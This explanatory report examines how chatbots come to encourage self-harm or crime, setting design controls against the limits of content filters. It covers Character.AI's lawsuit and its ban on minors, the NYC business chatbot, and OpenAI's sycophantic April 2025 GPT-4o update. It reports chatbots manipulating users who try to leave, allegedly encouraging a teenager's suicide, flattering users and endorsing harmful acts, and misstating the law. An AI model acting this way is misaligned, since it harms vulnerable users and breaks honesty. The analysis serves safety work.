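# Stopping AI products from encouraging self-harm or crime: design controls and the limits of content filters

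## How a chatbot comes to encourage harm, and where it can be stopped

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language, and the best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. People use them for almost anything, from homework to family quarrels. A small share of users mention thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and some describe plans to hurt other people or break the law. Companies train their chatbots to discourage such plans and suggest a helpline, but the training does not always work. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, and conceded that its safeguards had at times not worked as intended.

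Remedies fall into two broad kinds, design controls and content filters. A design control is a change to the product that removes or weakens a push toward harm, such as a limit on session length or a different way of training the model. A content filter, or guardrail classifier, is a separate model that labels a user's message or a chatbot's answer as allowed or harmful. A filter can act only on text it labels harmful, so it can miss encouragement that reads like friendliness or routine office advice.

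### From language model to product

Developers first pre-train a model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months, from which it learns a wide range of patterns. The pre-trained model can continue a cruel passage about as readily as a kind one, and it has no consistent way of treating the user. Developers give it one in post-training. They train the model further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer.

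A chatbot product combines a model with other components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, uses OpenAI's products as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. One component may be a filter on inputs or outputs. Another is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations. Other components are features that users would notice, such as characters with names and faces, notifications, and persistent memory, which carries earlier conversations into later ones.

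### Attention, agreement and error

The way a product earns money can lead to features that push users toward harm. Companion chatbots, which sustain a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations, mostly earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so longer sessions usually bring in more revenue. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had the model GPT-4o play the user, making small talk for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Across 1,200 goodbyes, 37% of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user was about to miss.

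The tactics worked, at least in the short run. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people kept typing out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The same replies also made people more likely to want to quit the app. The audit cannot show whether the companies built in the tactics deliberately or whether they emerged from training on engaging dialogue. The experiments did not concern self-harm, but a connection is a reasonable inference, because the tactics give someone in a bad state a reason to stay when they are about to log off and perhaps talk to a friend.

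A model can also encourage harm by agreeing with the user. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so training on their ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted the agreeing model more and were less willing to repair a conflict with another person after using it.

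A chatbot can also be wrong about the law. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city's press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages." In March 2024, reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it basic questions. It told them that a business could take a cut of its workers' tips, that a shop could refuse cash, and that a landlord could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Taking workers' tips is illegal, city law has required businesses to accept cash since 2020, and landlords may not refuse vouchers except in rare cases.

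The city left the chatbot online, Offenhartz reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised fixes, and his chief adviser compared the errors to the early days of online maps. Officials added a notice telling visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. When the reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it again said yes, according to *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the tool would take. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February, 22 months after the first report, the city had taken it down with a note that the "beta test has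 ended," according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

A content filter would probably have done little here, because the questions were innocent and the answers polite. To flag the answer about tips as advice to break the law, a classifier would have had to apply New York labour law correctly, which the chatbot failed to do. The remaining options were to ground the answers better in the city's own pages, restrict the questions, or switch the chatbot off.

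### Where a company can step in

A company can act at five places, two of which come before the user types anything. One is the product's features. The company can remove goodbye messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, reduce how much the chatbot remembers, or suggest a break during a very long session, as ChatGPT does. The other is training, which OpenAI has used since early 2023 to teach its models to withhold self-harm instructions and answer supportively. OpenAI says ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later, because parts of the safety training can degrade as a conversation grows.

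A classifier can check a user's message before or while the model answers, and another can check the answer. OpenAI's free tool for outside developers, documented in its guide *Moderation*, does both and scores them separately. One of its categories covers a speaker who expresses an intent to self-harm, which fits the user's messages. Another covers encouragement of self-harm or instructions for it, which fits the chatbot's answers. The tool also has a category for advice on illegal acts. However, if a product shows the words as the model produces them, the tool's scores for the answer arrive only after it is complete, when the user may already have read it.

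A deeper weakness of reading messages one at a time is that a request can look ordinary but mean something else after an hour of despair. OpenAI discusses this problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft make a related point about the chatbot's replies. One affectionate reply may be harmless where fifty are not, and the effect depends on the user, about whom the classifier knows nothing. So they built detectors for eight behaviours in a chatbot's answers, including presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships and promising to agree with the user whatever happens. They propose counting these behaviours over time without calling any single reply harmful. They leave open whether a high count predicts harm to anyone, but the approach does let a classifier detect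 some of the friendly-looking text.

The fifth place is the company's response to a flag. The company may only log it, or it may show a helpline, block the answer, send the conversation to a human reviewer, alert someone the user knows, or call the police. Anthropic can also respond to a flag by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation to steer the next answer.

Since each of these places leaks, it helps if they leak in different spots. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury that Ash's safety classifier had missed. In 77 of them the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway, because its own training covered the gap. (Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and clinicians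 looked only at conversations that another model had picked out, so there may have been more misses than 80.)

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier of this sort produces a score, typically between 0 and 1, with higher values for greater confidence that the text or image belongs to a harmful category. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence, which the tool flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it did not. Developers who work from the raw scores have to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. OpenAI warns that policies that rely on the scores may need recalibrating when it updates the model.

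No threshold perfectly separates harmful messages from harmless ones, because their scores overlap. "I can't do this any more" may come from someone in danger or from a student with an essay due. Lowering the threshold flags more of the people in danger, but also more of the students. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Raising the detection rate without causing more false alarms requires a better classifier or more context.

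OpenAI's own figures show that its moderation tool does not cleanly separate harmful text from harmless text. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the tool a score in each category that summarizes its performance across all possible thresholds, with 1 being perfect. On public test data in September 2024, the tool scored 0.826 on expressions of intent to self-harm and 0.673 on self-harm instructions. In August 2025, OpenAI said that harmful answers had slipped through because a classifier underestimated their severity, and that it was "tuning those thresholds". But if a company makes an unchanged classifier trigger more readily, it will also trigger more often on harmless text.

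A stricter rule for flagging conversations sometimes does little harm. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge each of 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025 four times. Flagging a conversation after one positive verdict gave 576 flags, while requiring three would have given 258. Only a review by clinicians could show what the stricter rule would have missed. Among the 318 conversations it would have dropped, they found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources.

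### One million users

How likely a flag is to be correct depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of harmful cases among everything the classifier screens. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 1,000,000 weekly users would have about 1,500 such users each week.

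Suppose a filter screens a million people, catches 90% of the 1,500 it should flag, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are assumptions, and they would be respectable for a filter. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 people.

| | Suicidal planning or intent | No such sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
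| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12%. For every user whom the filter rightly flags, it flags more than seven others. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*,

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Even detecting 100% of the people at risk would raise precision to only 13%, because the much larger group of people not at risk would still produce most of the flags. To make half of the flags correct at the original detection rate, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.135%. Screening individual messages lowers precision further. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and at that rate the original filter's precision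 would be roughly 4%.

OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially, which is to be expected because it uses imperfect detectors to find the rare conversations. If the true share were 0.3%, the filter's precision would rise to about 21%, but most of the conversations it flagged would still be false positives.

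The Ash study offers a real case to set beside the invented one. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the model judge had marked them, and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the 594 others, so its precision was six out of eleven, or 54.5%. That looks far better than 12%, but the judge's false alarm rate, 0.84%, is close to the invented filter's 1%. Most of the difference is the base rate: 1% of conversations in a mental-health app, against 0.15% of users in a general-purpose one. Carry the judge's error rates over to the million users above, and the precision drops to about 15%. (Six cases is also very few. The detection rate of 100% comes with a confidence interval that reaches down to 54%.)

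### What a flag can justify

A precision of 12% is good enough for some purposes. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude's conversations that triggers a banner with helplines and other sources of human support. It flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as apparently real ones, so a novelist may see the banner and carry on writing. An unneeded banner interrupts its reader for a second or two, and showing 9,985 of them a week seems justified to reach 1,350 people who might use it. The threshold for such a minor interruption should be low.

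Wrongly blocking an answer takes it away from someone who may have needed it. OpenAI warns in its guide that a refusal or other careful response can itself be flagged because it discusses the harmful subject, so a product that deleted every flagged answer could delete one containing a helpline number. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

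For anything more drastic, a company needs a second check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. When automated systems detect a possible danger, trained people review the case before any alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour. This second check should make alerts more accurate, because reviewers start from a pool in which 12% of the people are at risk, compared with 0.15% for the filter. If they too caught 90% of the people at risk and wrongly passed on 1% of the others, they would pass on 1,215 correct cases and about 100 wrong ones, a precision of 92%.

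That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, when a message that fools one will often fool the other. Akpinar and colleagues chained a lightweight classifier to a language-model judge in this way, and average precision on their test set was 0.86, compared with 0.76 for the classifier alone at its best threshold. A second check also misses some of the people the filter caught, so detection in the example falls from 90% to 81%. At five minutes a case, reviewing 11,335 flags takes about 945 hours a week for each million users.

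Even on optimistic assumptions, a filter followed by human review is not accurate enough to decide when to send the police. In a service with one million users, acting on the filter alone would mean 9,985 police visits a week to wrongly flagged people. Human review would reduce that to about 100, but ChatGPT has hundreds of times as many users. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. A small team did review threats against other people, and could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent risk of serious physical harm.

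## Character.AI: removing open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI is a companion chatbot service where people hold long conversations with invented characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. (Julian De Freitas, who led the study of goodbyes, is a different person.) In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. This followed a 14-year-old's death, a lawsuit by his mother and a year of milder controls.

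### Features that hold a user

Users have created millions of characters, including imitation parents, girlfriends and figures from television, according to *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a note on the case by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A lonely teenager can therefore find or write the companion he most wants, and it is always available. Some characters carried labels such as "Therapist", which could lead a user to confide in the app instead of seeing a professional.

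Characters also engage in romantic role-play. Users who become attached can feel that leaving is a betrayal. The role-play is also dangerous because the model may keep answering in character after the user has stopped pretending.

Megan Garcia, the mother who sued, alleged that voice calls mislead younger users into thinking the chatbots are human, National Law Review reported. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) lists smaller features with the same effect: the app shows three dots, as if a person were typing, and characters write "Uhm" and often insist they are real people when a user asks.

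The characters are available at any hour, whereas a friend eventually ends the conversation to go to bed, which gives a distressed person a chance to sleep or talk to someone else. The company can also contact users who have left the app. According to the complaint, it emailed Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, about the app several times.

Garcia's filings describe these effects but don't measure them, and a teenager who is already unhappy may use the app more because of it. However, there is experimental evidence on the effect of a chatbot's reply to a goodbye.

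### Replies to a goodbye

Character.AI was one of the six apps in the farewell study. De Freitas and colleagues collected each app's replies to 200 goodbyes and judged 53 of Character.AI's, or 26.5%, to be manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness app. The study's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31%. The differences between apps suggest that a company can avoid such replies.

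The researchers measured the effect on time spent by having 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the experiment, then say goodbye and receive one of six replies. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain farewell and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The other four replies, including a guilt-inducing plea and one in which the character grabs the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Many of those who wrote back were only being polite, and three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

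In a further experiment, the teasing reply was equally effective after chats of 5 and 15 minutes, so it does not depend on a long attachment. It also did not make people more inclined to quit the app, although the needy and coercive replies did. A company that tracked only cancellations would therefore miss the most effective tactic. However, the participants were adults in a paid study, and the largest effect was about 80 extra seconds. The experiments provide little evidence about a teenager who comes back every night for months.

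### The Windsor Castle intruder

A companion chatbot on Replika had already encouraged a British man, Jaswant Singh Chail, in his plan to kill the Queen. The BBC (2023) reported that he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a rope ladder and a loaded crossbow, and that a royal protection officer found him near the private apartments about two hours later. Chail told the officer why he had come, and surrendered.

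In October 2023 a London judge sentenced Chail to nine years' custody and a further five on licence. The legal blog obiterj (2023) notes that the judge also applied the Mental Health Act, so it would be wrong to blame the attack on the app alone. The case shows that a companion chatbot's agreeableness can reinforce a plan for violence as readily as it can reinforce despair. Chail was an adult, so a rule for minors would not have covered him.

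### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell lived in Florida and began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after turning 14. According to the complaint, he became withdrawn, gave up basketball and searched for old devices when his parents took away his phone. He paid the $9.99 monthly subscription with a card meant for school snacks. A therapist who didn't know about the app saw him five times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

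He talked mostly with chatbots named after *Game of Thrones* characters, including Daenerys Targaryen. The complaint alleges that this chatbot told him it loved him, took part in sexual role-play and kept bringing up his suicidal thoughts after he mentioned them. It also alleges that when he voiced doubts about a plan, the chatbot told him they were no reason to hold back. He died in February 2024, aged 14. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that on his last night he asked the chatbot what it would say if he could come home to it right away, and it answered, "Please do, my sweet king."

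A content filter should catch the alleged remark about a plan, at least if it also checks the preceding message. The last reply is much harder to catch because, out of context, it is an affectionate line in a fantasy story. A classifier would have to account for what "home" had come to mean to this user over many months.

Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in October 2024. Google had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Her main claim was strict liability for a defective design, under which a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves the maker was careless. She argued that a safer design was feasible at little extra cost. She also claimed negligence and failure to warn parents.

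The company asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) describes its three main arguments. First, the company argued that the characters' messages were expression, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from this kind of lawsuit, as courts had held for other media even after a young person's suicide. Second, it argued that users had their own right to receive the messages. This argument let the company avoid saying whether the chatbot or its makers were speaking. Third, it argued that product liability law did not cover a service that delivers words and ideas.

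On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so she did not decide what caused Sewell's death. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Morrison Foerster quotes her as writing that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

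The judge ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech, according to a report carried by the Free Speech Center. She left that question open and faulted the company for not explaining why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had found the company's language models not to be speech.

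### Design, words and what a court can order

Besides damages, Garcia sought an order that would have made the characters less engaging and less lifelike, as Calvert notes. Whether a judge could grant it depends on whether the fault lies in the app's design or in the characters' words. A court can treat a badly designed app much like a lawnmower without a blade guard, an example from Dobson Santiago (2026) in *The Listener’s First Amendment*, and require a safer one. But an order to change the words restricts speech, so the court must apply the much harder First Amendment test.

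A court order requiring the company to check users' ages or stop emailing children would fairly clearly regulate design, because it wouldn't address what characters may write. An order barring characters from telling a child they love him would regulate content almost directly. An order requiring a character to drop its role when a user mentions suicide would fall somewhere in between, because it concerns how the system works but also dictates part of an answer.

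Dobson Santiago accepts the distinction but thinks it is weakest in the cases that matter most, such as a chatbot built to hold a teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, because the defect there is what the chatbot says. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, rejects the distinction altogether. He argues that designing an app is expression, and that nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app says. He doubts that a court could order even age checks, and holds that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them online "until we hear otherwise". On this view, an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the state may not require them.

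Features and expression overlap, as Goldman says, but not every feature is expression. An email calling a child back to the app works regardless of content, and so does the absence of a closing time. But the digital-rights group EFF points out that if chatbot output had no speech protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Conway's split avoids that result but leaves romantic role-play, perhaps the most important feature in this case, as a borderline case.

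A company can withdraw a feature from its own product for any reason, but teenagers could challenge a court-ordered ban on chat as a limit on their right to receive speech.

### From warnings to removal

Character.AI tightened its controls in steps. Garcia alleged that the company rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and up until about July 2024, then raised the rating to 17. Children left one-star reviews in Apple's App Store complaining that they could no longer use it.

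In December 2024, after the lawsuit, Character.AI introduced measures aimed at teenagers and at worries about addiction, including a separate model for teenagers, content filters and notices, according to techyes' *Character.ai responds to a wrongful death lawsuit aimed at its chatbots*. These left the basic relationship between user and character in place. A notice that a character is not real helps a user who is confused about that, but it does little for one who knows it and is attached anyway. The teenage model also protected only teenagers who gave their true age. The company asked for a date of birth, and users could easily enter a false one, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site.

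On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would first limit them to two hours a day, then reduce the allowance over the following weeks. The first limit was loose, given that Garcia, citing press reports, had put average use at more than two hours a day. Teenagers would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters, but they would lose private, open-ended conversation and most of the features that Garcia blamed.

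Under the ban, a classifier has to recognise minors instead of dangerous sentences. The company's own model estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a user chooses, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. (ChatGPT has since adopted a form of age prediction too.) TechBriefly (2025) reports that the company also planned to use outside services such as Persona, and to fall back on face scans or identity documents where those methods failed.

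Age is an easier target than suicide risk because minors are far more common among users than people at risk of suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general later counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among about 21 million American accounts, a base rate of 10%. If the age checks caught 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 1% of the adults, the same rates as the invented suicide filter, they would remove 1.89 million minors and 189,000 adults. Their precision would be about 91%, compared with 12% for that filter. Adults who were wrongly blocked could complain and show a document to prove their age. But 210,000 minors would keep their access, and they would have good reason not to report the error.

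### What the ban changed

There appears to be no public study of whether the ban reduced self-harm, or of how many teenagers lied about their age or moved to another app. A fall in chats by known minors on Character.AI would not answer these questions, because teenagers who did either would also drop out of that count.

Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but it raised questions about how the age checks would work and about wider harms from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost their chatbot companions, and asked the state to issue a public warning. The company replied that it had consulted online-safety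 experts, was cutting chat hours gradually and had given users lists of other forums and mental-health resources.

Her worry has some support. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. That is a reason to phase a companion out and offer help during the process, but hardly a reason to keep it, because leaving may become harder the longer a teenager uses the app. Nobody seems to have measured whether four weeks was long enough.

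### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

Garcia's case and five later suits against the company settled in January 2026, according to Dobson Santiago. The company did not disclose the amounts, Harrison Dupré reported. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's order. The order remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other plaintiffs can cite but other judges need not follow. The ban on open-ended chat for minors was therefore the company's own decision, and no judgment requires a later owner to keep it.

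Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included users' conversations. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the use of that data, and that the draft sale contract contained none of them. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, made the opening bid of $10 million on terms that set no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). By then, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale.

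On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs the winner, with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The service will keep running, and adults will keep their characters and chat histories. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that minors' accounts and data will not go to the buyer. The court still has to approve the deal, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

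Leaving the accounts out of the sale answers the most obvious objection, but the buyer also gets the AI models, and Garcia alleged that the company had trained its models on users' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. He recalls that in a test by two consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep anything the user shared "just between you and me".

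In its announcement, the company describes the buyer as committed to its safety standards but does not mention the ban on open-ended chat. The sale may also make the ban harder to enforce, because a teenager who returns will need a new account, which will have no history of chosen characters from which to estimate an age. The new owner will have the same commercial reason as the old one to keep people talking, and it could let teenagers back into open-ended chat unless a statute such as California's Adam's Law prohibits it.

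## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a model trained to agree

Character.AI's characters keep users engaged through romance and role-play, but an ordinary assistant can encourage a bad plan by agreeing with it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their ideas so freely that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This behaviour came from training, not from a feature OpenAI had added to produce it.

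### How ratings come to reward agreement

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of that training, makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the scores come from several reward signals. One common signal comes from a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would pick.

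A slight taste for agreement among the raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose that people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers with probability *p*. In the standard mathematical treatment, training that runs to its optimum changes the odds of an agreeable answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β),

where β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. If raters prefer agreement only 55% of the time and β is 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time will agree about 88% of the time.

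Developers guard against this by combining several signals, which at OpenAI include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The result depends on how each signal is weighted. For example, the main signal might score a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while a user-feedback signal scores it two points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it scores 0.2 points higher.

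How much sycophancy comes from this stage is in dispute. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. If larger models behave the same way, cleaning up the ratings would leave most of the sycophancy in place, and developers would also have to change the example answers they train on.

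That does not rule out the ratings as a cause of the April update's sycophancy. The three open models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, whereas OpenAI used people's reactions to a live product. GPT-4o also became noticeably more sycophantic from one version to the next.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it saw beforehand

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records how the user felt about an answer at the time, generally before acting on it.

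In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

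Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the other results were good. But the A/B test, like the training it was supposed to check, relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it could miss the same problems.

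The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained about the flattery, some of which was dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement and got it. OpenAI wrote that the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

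OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that personality or behaviour problems could now block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These checks address what went wrong, but they will work only if the company is willing to hold back a model that its users like. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that the whole industry had the problem.

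### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026 by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, is the best-known evidence that the problem extends beyond one model. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and counted how often each endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and been told they were, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work.

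On the advice requests and Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. On the Reddit posts alone, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases and people did so in none. The 49% figure therefore appears to be a gap in percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

The 49% figure often appears as a finding about deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct, as in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 1119* (2026). However, the researchers reported no human comparison for the harmful acts. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the models' own endorsement rate for those acts, which was 47%. That rate counts only answers that clearly took a side. The median model gave 1,432 such answers, so a typical model explicitly endorsed roughly one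 harmful statement in ten, or several hundred in total.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. Participants who got approval were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or make amends in the imagined dilemmas, and 10% less willing in the real conflicts. They were also more convinced that they were right. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

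Even so, participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. They judged both kinds of chatbot equally objective, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery.

### Do people want more of it?

These experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so they cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that didn't use one. The study's 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. They first said which way they leaned, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

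The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the arguments and took the slant into account. The effect was weaker with the more sycophantic chatbot, but its users did not end up further apart than people who decided alone. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

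The two sets of results are consistent if people like a chatbot that takes their side but tire of one that overdoes it. A company that follows its users' tastes would then avoid the worst flattery but have little reason to remove the rest. Neither study provides much evidence about people in a crisis. Averaging results over people deciding how to invest could easily make it hard to detect the rare user who takes agreement as permission.

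### Why a filter misses it

In one of the Stanford prompts, a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. A model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. As with New York's chatbot, the question is innocent and the answer is polite, so a content filter would have no reason to flag either.

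The harm comes from the model agreeing with the user. "That makes sense" is a good reply to someone who has decided to see a doctor, but a bad one to someone who has decided to stop seeing one. To distinguish the two cases, a classifier would have to assess the message and the answer together and determine what a sensible adviser would have said. Language models can do this with some success, and researchers use them to compare models or survey past conversations, where an error doesn't block anyone's answer.

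In April 2025, OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the product, first with a new system prompt and then by returning to an older model. Similar small changes can help elsewhere. According to Stanford, Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

### The attorneys general's letter

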